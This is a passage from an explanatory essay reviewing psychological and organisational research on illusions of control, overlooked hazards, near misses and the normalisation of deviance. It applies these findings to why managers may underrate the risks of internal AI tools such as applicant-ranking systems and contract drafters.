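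Karsh and colleagues subtly varied how effective participants' actions were. In two experiments acting raised the risk of losing real money, and in a third it reduced the risk. In all three, people acted more when their actions were effective, whether or not they had noticed the manipulation. The researchers concluded that effective action motivates people to act but does not make them seek risk as such. Someone who gives a responsive AI system more and more tasks may therefore be responding to the pleasure of getting results, without having decided that the system is safe.

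In *Sense of agency and decision making*, Ashby (2026) theorises that a stronger sense of agency makes more of the brain's dopamine cells available to respond to events. He predicts that good outcomes will then seem more valuable while bad ones change little, and that people will take more risks. They might still judge the danger accurately and take more risks only because the gains look more attractive, which would not be a misjudgement of risk as defined here. In support, he cites a study in a Reno casino, where craps players made more bets of every kind when they threw the dice themselves. Ashby concedes that betting more often is easily confused with being more willing to accept risk, and that the theory needs more rigorous tests.

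Predictability may affect risk-taking more than a sense of agency does. *Sense of Agency and Risk-Taking* (Imaizumi, 2026) reports experiments in which a delay between action and result made people feel less certain and take fewer risks, but did not change their sense of agency. Making outcomes more predictable affected feelings of certainty, risk-taking and sense of agency. An AI system that answers immediately and in a familiar format could therefore encourage risk-taking even among staff who do not think they control it.

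Feeling a loss of control can also make people more careful about unrelated things. In *Spillover Effects of Loss of Control on Risky Decision-Making*, researchers made some participants feel that they had lost control, then had everyone play a game in which each further step could cost them their winnings. The first group took 9.6 steps on average, and the comparison group took 11.8. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.026), but this is a single experiment.

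These experiments mostly measure what people do, while the perception premise is about how dangerous people think something is. The experiments make it plausible that feeling effective changes behaviour, but they give much less reason to think it does so by making the danger look smaller.

### People also underrate their control

Participants in lottery experiments have no control, so they can err only by thinking they have some. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, studied what happens when people do have control. In one experiment, which Collins describes in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, participants clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen. When clicking worked 0% or 15% of the time, they tended to think they had more control than they did. When it worked 85% of the time, they thought they had less. At 100% they were about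 right. In all three of the paper's studies, people with a great deal of control underestimated it.

They explain both errors in the same way: people estimate their control imperfectly. One simple way to write this is

felt control = w × real control + (1 − w) × starting guess,

where w, between 0 and 1, is how closely people track the facts. With w at 0.6 and a starting guess of 50%, someone with 15% control would estimate 29%, and someone with 85% would estimate 71%. The formula wrongly predicts an underestimate at 100%, perhaps because a click that never fails is easy to recognise.

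The data in *Keeping The Illusion Of Control Under Control* should be treated with caution because Francesca Gino later faced accusations, which she denied, of falsifying data in other papers. Some of her co-authors set up a website, Many Co-Authors, to record where the data in their joint work had come from. In his April 2024 entry on the site's page for this paper, Don Moore states that Gino handled all the data files and that he never had access to the raw data. He also reports that a preregistered replication of Study 2, with open data, largely reproduced the original results. This restores a good deal of confidence in Study 2, but his entry mentions no replication of the other two studies.

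If the finding holds, it is the most serious objection to using the control premise to explain misjudgement. Suppose an organisation has 80% control over an internal system and 30% over a public one. With the values of w and the starting guess used above, it would estimate 68% and 38%. The real difference of 50 points would feel like 30, so the organisation would give internal use too little credit for being easier to control. Whatever the numbers, if w and the starting guess are the same for both systems, the felt difference is w times the real one and can never be larger.

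An organisation would exaggerate the difference between its control over internal and public systems only if something else were involved, such as a higher starting guess for internal ones. If it had 40% control over each but started from guesses of 70% for internal systems and 30% for public ones, it would estimate 52% and 36%, a difference that did not exist. Kwon and Casper described a company's own premises and users who are employees as grounds for confidence. These could produce such a guess, but the mouse experiment does not show that they do.

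The finding also suggests that staff are most likely to overrate their control over systems they can barely steer, such as an agent that changes code faster than anyone can read it. They may underrate their control over a simple tool that does nothing until somebody presses a button. Underrating control can be harmful too. In a short essay, *Illusions of Control*, Moore argues that people who think they have no influence give up on things they could change. He cites an experiment in which obese people became less inclined to diet after reading that a medical association had classed obesity as a disease. Similarly, a personnel department that believes it has no say over a vendor's software may never ask the vendor to change it.

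### When overrating control is the cheaper mistake

Gossner and Steiner (2018) argue in *On the Cost of Misperception* that overrating one's control can be sensible for a mind that cannot avoid errors. They consider a person who has either much or little influence over her own well-being, where p is the true probability that she has much. Her memory is noisy, so when she makes a decision she recalls a different probability, q, and picks the option that looks best given q.

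A wrong belief costs her something only if it changes her choice. That happens when two options are exactly tied at some belief between p and q, so that one is better on one side of the tie and the other on the other side. The average loss is

L(p, q) = ∫ v″(s)(s − p) ds, taken from p to q.

Here v(s) is the average payoff of someone who correctly believes s. Its second derivative, v″(s), reflects how often options tie at the belief s and how sharply their payoffs diverge near those ties.

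Gossner and Steiner assume that, in most situations, a person's choices have larger consequences when she has more influence. The more influence she believes she has, the more her options seem to differ in value and the less often they seem equally good. Overestimating her influence is therefore less likely to change her choice than underestimating it by the same amount.

For example, suppose each option's payoff is one random component plus her influence times another, and both components have a standard deviation of 1. Her influence is 1 if she is the low type and 3 if she is the high type, and p is 0.5. By the formula, the loss from believing p is 0.3 is about 1.9 times the loss from believing it is 0.7. Since she cannot get rid of the noise in her estimate, she does best to overestimate p slightly.

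The argument gives a reason why evolution or experience might leave people with an illusion of control, but it does not show that the illusion is harmless for an organisation using AI. In the model, decision-makers bear their own losses, whereas when a recruiter overrates her control over a ranking tool, much of the harm falls on applicants. The bias also helps only on average, across the mix of decisions for which it developed. If the consequences of people's choices were usually larger when they had little influence, the same mathematics would favour underrating control. An organisation can also record how often its staff catch an AI system's errors instead of relying on memory.

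### The right to adjust an algorithm

The experiments closest to office AI are in Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Participants made forecasts for money and could use predictions from a statistical model they knew was imperfect. They were considerably more willing to use the model if they could adjust its predictions, even if only slightly, and the amount of adjustment allowed made little difference.

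In these experiments, people who could adjust the model's predictions made better forecasts because they relied more on the model, which outperformed them. Their mistake before that had been to distrust it. The worrying finding for internal AI is that people hardly cared how much they could change. If a little control makes people accept a system as easily as a lot does, staff may accept a poor system as readily as a good one as long as they can edit its output. However, accepting a system does not mean thinking it harmless, and the participants may simply have liked having a say.

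Many organisations give staff a different kind of control by having a person approve an AI system's output. This can improve accuracy, but it can also give a false sense of control, like the "stopper" button on a slot machine that Clark and Wohl describe. The button stops the reels after the machine has determined the result, yet many players who win with it feel that they caused the win. To tell whether review gives real control, one needs to compare how much it raises confidence with how much it raises accuracy. Suppose an AI system gets 90% of cases right and a reviewer catches one in ten of its errors without adding any. Accuracy rises to 91%. If managers who know about the reviewer expect 96%, they are assuming that the reviewer catches six errors in ten.

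An experimenter could test whether felt control leads managers to misjudge risk by showing them identical AI output and truthfully telling only half of them that a colleague checks it. Some extra confidence in that half would be justified, so the result would be direct evidence of misjudgement only if their confidence exceeded the other half's by more than the colleague's checking justifies. Recruiters who follow AI advice they could overrule are a real-world case of the same problem.

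### From individuals to organisations

The panic experiment and the work on volition support the first half of the perception premise, that people who feel able to control a danger tend to judge it to be smaller. Most of the remaining evidence is indirect, and all of it comes from individuals. Many of the participants were students or online workers playing for small sums. Klusowski and colleagues deliberately offered tiny prizes because earlier work suggested that the illusion of control is stronger when little is at stake. If so, executives deciding about an expensive system might be less prone to it. But many internal uses of AI begin with decisions that nobody regards as expensive.

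A group's error can also be larger or smaller than an individual's. If ten managers misjudge their control in different directions, their errors partly cancel out when they decide together. If they all overrate it for the same reason, such as a successful first month, discussion will not remove the error and may make them more confident in it. The experiments do not cover cases where an organisation splits control between a vendor, an IT department and a recruiter, each of whom judges their own part correctly and relies on the others for the rest.

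The experiments also differ from internal AI use in who gets hurt. The gamblers risked their own money, and the patients with the dial breathed the gas themselves. Nordgren and colleagues' mechanism depends on people imagining regret, and people can more easily imagine regretting harm to themselves than harm to an applicant they will never meet. An organisation that chooses to use AI internally might therefore see it as less risky than the experiments would suggest, because the people who make that choice do not expect to suffer from the AI's mistakes.

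## Experiments on hazards that go unnoticed

Surveys cannot measure how people judge a danger that nobody has mentioned. Experimenters can get closer by showing one group only part of a problem, showing another group all of it, and comparing their answers. The first group does not know that anything is missing, so it cannot fear the missing part the way people fear some hidden hazards.

### Causes left out of a list

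Organisations often assess a risk by working through a list of things that could go wrong. In *Fault trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested what happens when the list is incomplete. A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. Theirs covered why a car might not start, with branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, the engine, mischief and "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 failures came from each branch.

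In *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), the 93 students who saw the whole tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems" and 39% under the starting system, ignition and mischief combined. A second group saw a tree without those three branches, so they should have put 46.8% under "all other problems". They put only 14% there and gave the rest to the causes they could see, which raised the battery's share from 26% to 43%. The researchers also tested a tree with different branches missing, then repeated the study with professional mechanics who had about 15 years' experience.

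| Who saw the shortened tree | Missing branches | Correct share for "all other problems" | Share they gave | Part of the gap they allowed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

"Correct" here means consistent with the answers of similar people who saw the whole tree. Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the gap as the students. That seems too harsh, since the mechanics allowed for about two and a half times as much of the gap as the students did. But the study had only 29 mechanics in all, and those who saw the shortened tree still missed more than half of the gap, even though they dealt with the subject every day.

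People can misjudge each cause's share of the failures and still be right about how often cars fail to start. Participants in a second study therefore estimated the overall likelihood that a car would fail to start, and those who saw a shortened tree gave lower estimates than those who saw the full one. This result bears most directly on the perception premise, because leaving out causes made the whole danger seem smaller.

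Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, distinguish three possible explanations. People may not think of the missing causes (availability). They may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and so count some ignition faults as battery faults (ambiguity). Or they may assume that whoever drew the diagram included everything important (credibility). Only the first is clearly a failure of attention, and the third is a form of trust that is often reasonable. A manager who reads a software vendor's list of risks could also assume it includes everything important, though the vendor has less reason than a psychologist to make the list complete.

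How a list divides up the causes also affects people's answers. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people judged a branch more important when the diagram split it in two, although adding detail to the whole tree had only small effects. If a company's risk form has separate lines for a public chatbot's insults, wrong advice, data leaks and legal threats, but a single line for "internal tools", managers may rate the chatbot as riskier partly because of the layout.

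### What comes to mind

People without a list have to rely on memory. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. It usually works, because common things are easier to recall than rare ones, but it fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall.

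In one study, 152 people judged whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but words that begin with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place, such as "ask". Of the 152, 105 chose first place for most of the letters. The typical estimate was that each letter appeared first twice as often as third, but K actually appears third twice as often as first. In another version of the study, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

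A second study is closer to what happens with incidents at work, because the researchers controlled exactly what people heard. Participants listened to a recording of 39 names, 19 of very famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Those asked to write down the names they remembered recalled an average of 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the others. Another 99 people judged whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Similarly, a manager who has heard about 19 chatbot blunders that reached the newspapers and 20 errors in an office tool that somebody quietly corrected could think the chatbot blunders were more numerous.

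Slovic and colleagues found similar errors when students and League of Women Voters members estimated how many Americans die each year from 41 causes. As a starting point, the researchers told them that motor vehicle accidents killed about 50,000. On average, they put homicide at about 5,600 deaths and diabetes at about 1,500. The actual figures were about 18,900 and 39,000, so they thought homicide was nearly four times as common as diabetes when it was about half as common. They tended to overestimate dramatic causes. The causes they underestimated mostly kill one person at a time, attract little notice and are common in non-fatal form.

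A follow-up study counted reports of deaths in two American newspapers in alternate months over a year. One newspaper reported 278 deaths from homicide and none from diabetes, and the other reported 208 from homicide and one from diabetes. People's estimates of how often each cause kills correlated closely with the coverage, even after the researchers adjusted for true death rates (partial correlations of 0.89 and 0.85). Slovic and colleagues caution that newspapers may print what readers already think important, so the correlation does not prove that coverage distorts judgement. The experiment with names is better evidence of cause, because its researchers chose which names would be famous.

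Errors in an applicant-ranking tool resemble the underestimated causes of death in that they affect one person at a time, nobody writes about them, and milder versions happen constantly. But availability does not always make internal systems seem safer. A recruiter who spent last week undoing the tool's mistakes remembers them better than anything the company's chatbot has done, and may overestimate how often the tool fails. Her chief executive, who has heard only about the chatbot, may underestimate it. So in ordinary firms too, the salience premise fits leaders better than the staff who use the system.

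Recent events can also limit how bad a failure people imagine. The geographer Robert Kates found that people on flood plains treated the worst flood they had recently experienced as a rough upper limit on the losses they needed to worry about. Similarly, a firm whose internal AI has done nothing worse than garble meeting notes may plan only for failures of that size.

### Learning from one's own experience

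*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared people who read about a risk with people who had to discover it. In the experiment, 100 students at the Technion in Israel chose between pairs of gambles. Half read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, one for each gamble, and each press showed a random outcome from that button's gamble. They could press as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money.

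One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. Among people who read the probabilities, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by pressing buttons. Across six such problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. In each problem, those who learned from experience chose as if they gave the rare outcome less weight than those who read a description.

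Part of the explanation is that people stopped early. They typically pressed the buttons 15 times, about seven times per button, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the choice just described, 12 of the 25 button-pressers had seen the large loss less often than its probability implied, and all 12 took the gamble, compared with six of the other 13.

A small sample tends to contain too few rare events even when the sampling is fair. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a gamble in which an event has a 10% chance of occurring on each draw. The expected number of events per person is two. About 285 people will see exactly two, 323 will see more, and 392 will see one or none. The average is still two, but more people see too few events than too many, because a few people see far more than two.

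Recent outcomes also seemed to influence people's choices more than earlier ones. The second half of the outcomes they saw predicted 75% of their choices, while the first half predicted only 59%. A rare event is seldom recent, so this would reduce its influence even in a long record.

Researchers dispute whether the effect has a psychological cause. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, reanalysed the data and attributed the effect almost entirely to sampling error, the difference between the true odds and what people happened to see. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, holds that people give small probabilities more weight than they deserve. Most of the button-pressers' choices fitted this theory when it was applied to the frequencies they had actually seen. In a new experiment with 46 students, people estimated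 the frequencies they had seen very accurately, with a typical correlation of 0.97. On this view, the effect arose because many people never saw the rare event, not because they misremembered or neglected it. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, replied that sampling error does not fully explain the underweighting.

The largest review mostly supports Fox and Hadar. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The average gap was 9.7 percentage points, much smaller than the original 36. Small samples were its main cause. When people decided for themselves when to stop sampling, they had not seen every possible outcome in 36% of cases. But some of the gap remained even when there was practically no sampling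 error.

How an organisation should correct the problem depends on which side is right. If people weigh what they have seen sensibly but have seen too little, pooling records from many departments or firms would help a great deal. If they also neglect rare events they have seen, even a complete record would not be enough.

Wulff and colleagues also found that the gap was about 20 points when one option was certain, but by one of their two measures the gap nearly disappeared when both options were risky. This limits what the experiments imply for office AI, because a firm deciding whether to let AI check invoices is usually comparing it with clerks who also make mistakes, so both options are risky. The experiments apply better to a choice between using an AI agent now and delaying it at a known cost.

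The research suggests one reason why managers might think the same failure less likely in an internal AI system than in a public one. They learn about public AI largely from descriptions, such as news stories and legal advice, which would tend to make them overestimate the chance of a rare failure. They learn about their own tools largely by using them, and because a rare failure probably won't occur in a short period of use, they would tend to underestimate its chance. Nobody in these experiments judged AI, so this is an inference.

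When nothing goes wrong, people may also come to feel more in control, as they did after early wins in Langer and Roth's guessing game. Slovic and colleagues point out that bad drivers make trip after trip without an accident, and each safe trip seems to confirm their skill.

### The arithmetic of a silent record

Suppose an AI tool causes serious harm once in 500 uses on average, and that each use is independent of the others. The chance that 200 uses pass without harm is

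(1 − 1/500)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67.

So two times out of three, the organisation has a clean record with a tool it might well have rejected if it had known the rate. If it notices only a quarter of harms, the rate of noticed harm falls to 1 in 2,000, and the chance of noticing no harm in 200 uses rises to about 90%.

Someone who does not know the true rate can reverse the calculation to find how high it could be without making a clean record surprising. Statisticians often set the limit at the rate where the chance of seeing no events falls to 5%. If p is the rate and n the number of uses, the limit is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 200 uses with no harm, the rate could still be as high as 3/200, or 1.5%. If an organisation notices only a fraction d of harms, the limit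 becomes 3/(nd). An organisation that notices a quarter of harms can therefore exclude only rates above about 6% after 200 uses with a clean record.

| Uses | Chance of no harm | Chance of no noticed harm | Highest plausible rate if all harms are noticed | Highest plausible rate if a quarter are noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 67% | 90% | 1.5% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 61% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| 5,000 | Under 0.01% | 8% | 0.06% | 0.24% |

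The second and third columns assume the true rate of 1 in 500. The last two assume that the organisation knows only that it has noticed nothing.

After 1,000 uses, the tool has probably done harm, but the organisation is still more likely than not to have noticed none. An organisation that has noticed no harm by then has a 78% chance of having missed at least one case. Poor detection would be expected to produce this result even without bias. Managers misjudge the risk when they assume that no harm occurred because none was noticed.

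The invented retail chain noticed only 2.5% of the errors made by its internal applicant-ranking tool, so 200 uses without a noticed error rule out only error rates above about 60%. It noticed 15% of the public chatbot's errors, so the same record for the chatbot rules out rates above about 10%. A record with no noticed errors is therefore much weaker evidence of a low error rate for the internal tool than for the public one.

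An organisation can learn more from a few careful checks than from a long period with no reported harm. If an auditor picks 50 uses at random, examines each thoroughly enough to catch any harm, and finds none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 6% on the rate of harm. The organisation needed 200 uses to reach the same limit when it noticed only a quarter of harms. Checking also helps to establish the detection rate, which the organisation would otherwise have to guess.

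The assumption of independence does not hold for real systems. If a flaw affects every applicant with a career gap, 200 uses on applicants without a gap provide no evidence about it. A model update can also change the failure rate suddenly, which makes earlier uses much weaker evidence.

People who consider one use at a time may not notice how the risk accumulates. *Accident probabilities and seat belt usage* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1978) argues that motorists who think about each trip separately are unlikely to wear a seat belt, because the chance of injury on a single trip may be too small to worry them. An employee using an AI system may likewise dismiss a 0.2% chance of harm from one use, but over 1,000 such uses the chance of at least one harm is 86%.

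### Lucky escapes

Sometimes a record includes a near miss, which ought to be a warning. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that managers instead count it as a success and feel safer afterwards.

In one experiment, people assessed the manager of an unmanned space mission who had skipped checks under time pressure. Some read that the mission went smoothly. Others read that a design flaw caused a problem after launch, but the spacecraft survived because it happened to be at a fortunate angle to the sun. A third group read that the same flaw destroyed the spacecraft because the angle was unfortunate. The manager's decisions were identical in all three versions. Participants judged him about as favourably after the lucky escape as after the smooth mission, and less favourably after the loss.

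In another experiment, people decided whether to risk driving a Mars rover in bad weather. Dillon and Tinsley showed everybody the same data on failures, but gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more willing to drive. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the calculated risk from the risk that people feel, and mainly the felt risk seemed to fall. Outside the laboratory, NASA saw damaged seals on shuttle flights that returned safely, and later lost *Challenger*.

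Feeling safer after a narrow escape can be reasonable. If people don't know how likely a storm is to wreck a rover, several safe trips through storms are some evidence that rovers can withstand them. In the experiment, though, people already had the failure data, so a few lucky trips added little evidence. The reason no harm occurred also matters. Suppose an AI agent wrongly deletes a folder and the firm restores it from the nightly backup. If the backup covers every folder, a safeguard has worked, and some reassurance is justified. If one folder in ten has no backup, the firm was lucky. After ten such deletions, the chance of at least one permanent loss is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Nine wrongful deletions in a row would be a reason to stop the agent, but if every folder was recovered, users might become more relaxed about it.

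A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they see it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied choices about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the later danger and took more risk. People who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to take precautions. Writing "we lost nothing only because that folder happened to have a backup" in an incident report should therefore do more to prevent the next loss than writing "the backup saved the files", though both can be true.

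A near miss can affect people's judgement only if they hear about it. If an agent deletes a folder that nobody opens for a year, its users stay as confident as before. The near-miss effect therefore applies to events that people see and misread, while the arithmetic of silence applies to events they never see.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Describing near misses as failures that almost happened is the remedy with the most direct support, because changing the description in the 2012 experiments changed what people chose. Most of those choices were hypothetical, and the experiments do not show that incident reports written this way reduce accidents.

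Another remedy is to imagine that a project has already failed and explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein calls this exercise a premortem. It draws on 1989 experiments by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, in which people gave more reasons for an event when told to treat it as certain. Placing the event in the past made little difference by itself. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 people evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic at a university. A premortem lowered confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons or criticising it.

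Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident, and the study did not test whether the plan would have worked. A premortem addresses the problem in the fault-tree experiment, since it makes people search for causes that are not on the list. A team could run one for an internal AI tool in an hour. Companies have adopted the method widely, but there is little controlled evidence that it has prevented failures in real projects.

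General instruction seems to help less. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people received a 20-minute lecture on probability and on matching their confidence to their accuracy, then judged which of two causes of death was more common. Their performance improved somewhat, but they still gave odds of 50 to 1 or higher on about a third of the questions. Only 83% of those answers were correct, whereas odds of 50 to 1 imply 98%.

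Comparing a case with similar past cases is the method with the best evidence from outside the laboratory. Forecasters start with how often projects of this kind have gone wrong, rather than how this one could, and adjust from there. In a four-year forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies, people predicted real political and economic events. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that those who received less than an hour of training were roughly 6% to 11% more accurate than those who received none. The training covered several techniques, and forecasters who mentioned comparison cases in their explanations tended to be the most accurate.

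Planners have used the same method to estimate the cost of large projects. The promoters of Edinburgh's tram line forecast that it would cost £320 million. A comparison with earlier rail projects suggested an 80% chance that it would cost less than £400 million. The line eventually cost £776 million, so the comparison improved the estimate but still left it far too low.

Both of these successes relied on outcomes that everyone could see, such as election results and the final bills for tram lines. An organisation that looks for past cases like its own applicant-ranking tool will mostly find the ones that somebody detected, and if other firms also miss most of their errors, the comparison will be too reassuring. The method would work much better with a sample of checked outputs from each firm than with a list of reported incidents.

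Making a hazard more prominent can also lead people to overestimate it. Researchers in genetic engineering publicly raised the remote risk that newly created organisms might escape from laboratories. Slovic and colleagues report that leaders in the field soon regretted this, as speculation grew and many people lost sight of how hypothetical the danger was. One vivid story, told to make managers take the risk of internal AI seriously, could cause a similar overreaction. A measured failure rate is less memorable, but managers can use it to correct their impressions.

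## Studies of managers and organisations

A manager who lets staff use an AI tool makes that decision for an organisation, with a budget to meet and a superior to satisfy. Research on managers is closer to this situation than the experiments are, although the classic studies are about investments, oil tankers and spacecraft.

### How managers think about risk

March and Shapira (1987) report in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* that executives are quite insensitive to estimates of probability, that their decisions depend heavily on which performance targets have their attention, and that they distinguish sharply between taking risks and gambling. Decision theory, by contrast, treats a risky option as a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A textbook decision-maker weighs the average outcome against the variance, which is how widely the outcomes spread around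 that average.

Shapira also found that managers care more about how much they could lose than about how likely the loss is. This habit can make internal AI look safer than it is. Suppose a firm's public chatbot has a 1% chance each year of causing a £5 million lawsuit, and its internal invoice checker makes 1,000 errors a year that cost £200 each. The expected annual loss is £50,000 for the chatbot and £200,000 for the invoice checker, but a manager who compares the worst single events, £5 million and £200, will think the chatbot is riskier. At an AI developer, where the worst internal failure could be enormous, the same habit ought to make managers more worried about internal use.

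For *Risk Taking* (1995), Shapira surveyed 700 managers about their attitudes to risk and the decisions they had made. They imagined scenarios based on their own circumstances instead of estimating probabilities, and the need to stay in control strongly influenced how much risk they took. Unlike a probability, a scenario includes a role for the manager, so someone who imagines an AI tool failing can also imagine noticing the failure and fixing it. This does not protect the organisation against failures that nobody notices.

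Managers' distinction between risk-taking and gambling rests on a similar idea. Riabacke (2006), in *Managerial Decision Making Under Risk and Uncertainty*, explains that the managers Shapira studied thought a gambler faces odds that nobody can change, while a risk-taker can improve the odds with skill or information. Riabacke also cites Shapira's book for the finding that 73% of managers believed risk was manageable. Managers who think this way expect to keep influencing the outcome after they have chosen. This is a form of felt control that suits office life, where people can still change most decisions after making them.

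Managers' belief that they can control risk often has some basis. Wehrung, Lee and colleagues (1989) observe in *Adjusting Risky Situations* that experienced executives frequently try to change a risky situation, for example by bargaining, instead of just choosing among the options in front of them. Riabacke interviewed 12 managers at two Swedish forest companies, and all 12 said that a person with the right information, knowledge and experience could manage risk. When they ranked six ways of responding to a risky problem, they put collecting more information first and avoiding the risk fifth, below delaying the decision. They also mentioned practical methods, including pilot studies, checklists, insurance and contracts that leave part of the risk with the supplier, but only one said he tried to calculate the risk.

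A pilot study of an AI tool can reduce the risk of harm. Insurance and contracts mostly shift the cost of harm to someone else, and a contract that makes the vendor pay for errors does not help an applicant whom the tool wrongly ranks low. A manager who counts all of these as managing risk may feel more in control of the harm than she is.

But a general belief that one can manage risk lowers the perceived risk of both internal and public AI, so it does not produce the bias at issue. The bias would arise only if managers saw internal AI as risk-taking and public AI as closer to gambling. They might, because staff, unlike customers, follow instructions, but these studies did not test this.

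Performance targets can change how much risk managers accept even when their view of the danger stays the same. Laughhunn, Payne and Crum (1980), in *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns*, studied 224 managers from the United States, Canada and Europe. When returns were below target and the possible losses were not ruinous, 71% preferred a gamble to a sure result that was as good on average. When the researchers introduced ruinous losses for 75 of the managers, 64% of those 75 switched to avoiding risk. In Riabacke's study of Swedish managers, nine of the 11 who answered also preferred to gamble, choosing an 80% chance of losing 4 million kronor over a certain loss of 3 million, although the gamble was worse on average.

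In 1992 March and Shapira turned such findings into a model with two reference points, the target and survival. A manager who is thinking about survival takes more risk as the firm's resources grow. A manager who is thinking about the target takes a lot of risk when far below it, less when close to it, and little when just above it. Two managers of the same firm can therefore make opposite choices if one is thinking about survival and the other about the target.

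This could make a firm bolder with internal AI even when it judges the risk correctly. In a meeting about a public chatbot, lawyers may talk about lawsuits that could bankrupt the company. A meeting about an internal tool may concern a cost target that the department is missing. If so, managers will accept more danger from the internal tool even if they estimate the danger correctly in both cases. Bold decisions about internal AI are therefore poor evidence of misperception unless someone also asked the managers how dangerous they thought the system was.

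### Traders with an illusion of control

*Trading on illusions* is one of the few studies to measure people's illusion of control at work and compare it with their job performance. Fenton-O'Creevy, Nicholson and colleagues (2003) tested 107 people at four investment banks in London. The investment firm Alpha Architect (2014) lists them as 52 traders, 40 managers of traders and 15 senior managers. The participants played a computer game in which a line moved at random and pressing keys had no effect. The more successful they thought they had been in raising the line, the stronger the researchers judged their illusion to be.

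People with a stronger illusion earned less and received lower performance ratings from their managers, and both associations were statistically significant. Overrating one's control seems to be a disadvantage, at least in this job, which counts against the idea that the error is usually harmless or even useful. The result is consistent with Gossner and Steiner's model, which predicts a benefit only on average across many kinds of decision.

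The study measured everyone at one time, so it cannot establish that the illusion caused the poor results. It also did not measure perceived risk. A trader may know how risky a position is and still lose money because he thinks his skill caused random price movements.

Traders also learn that they were wrong faster than most users of internal AI do. A bank can count a trader's profits and losses every day, yet some of the 107 traders still had a strong illusion of control. A recruiter who overrates her ability to catch an applicant-ranking tool's mistakes gets almost no such feedback, and her pay probably doesn't suffer either, so she is even less likely than a trader to lose the illusion.

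### Getting used to warnings

A whole organisation can come to accept a hazard that would have alarmed it at first. The best-known account of this concerns the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket, where rubber seals had failed in the cold. Engineers had found damaged seals after several earlier flights.

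In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the American sociologist Diane Vaughan examined why NASA and the company that made the shuttle's boosters kept flying despite damage to the booster seals. She attributed this to the normalisation of deviance, a gradual process in which people redefine a departure from the standard as acceptable. The design did not allow for any seal damage, but when it appeared, engineers analysed it, concluded that there was still a margin of safety, and approved the next flight. They then compared later damage with what they had already accepted rather than with the original design. Nobody had to break a rule or hide anything. Each decision looked reasonable to people who knew the previous one, and only somebody who looked at the whole sequence would have noticed how far the standard had moved.

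The near-miss experiments showed how individuals misread a lucky escape. In Vaughan's account, an organisation can also write that misreading into its standards, so that new staff inherit it without having seen the escape. The same could happen with internal AI. A legal department might start by requiring a lawyer to read every contract its AI drafts. During a busy month, the lawyers read only the contracts the AI marks as unusual, and nothing seems to go wrong. The department makes this the official procedure, and a year later somebody suggests reading only one in five of the marked contracts. The lawyers approve each change because the previous one seemed to cause no problems, but they are also less likely to find a mistake when they check fewer contracts.

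Freudenburg (1992), in *Nothing Recedes Like Success*, puts more weight on NASA's failure to pass warnings upward and on its push to launch on a regular schedule, which he blames. Technical staff had warned, sometimes forcibly, against launching in the cold, but the people at the top said they had not heard about it. If the engineers were still alarmed, seal damage had not become normal to everyone. On Vaughan's account, however, their case was weaker because they had already accepted damaged seals several times, and so needed strong evidence that the cold made the danger worse.

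A harder objection is that accepting a deviation is often correct. Engineers routinely learn that some flaw is harmless, and these cases are rarely written about. Bad decisions are easy to identify in hindsight, but the theory is of little use unless people can tell normalisation from ordinary learning beforehand. One partial test is whether anyone can explain why the damage stopped where it did. For example, a legal department has learned something about the risk of leaving contracts unread if it has compared such contracts with a lawyer's own review, but if it merely hasn't received a complaint, it has only grown used to taking the risk.

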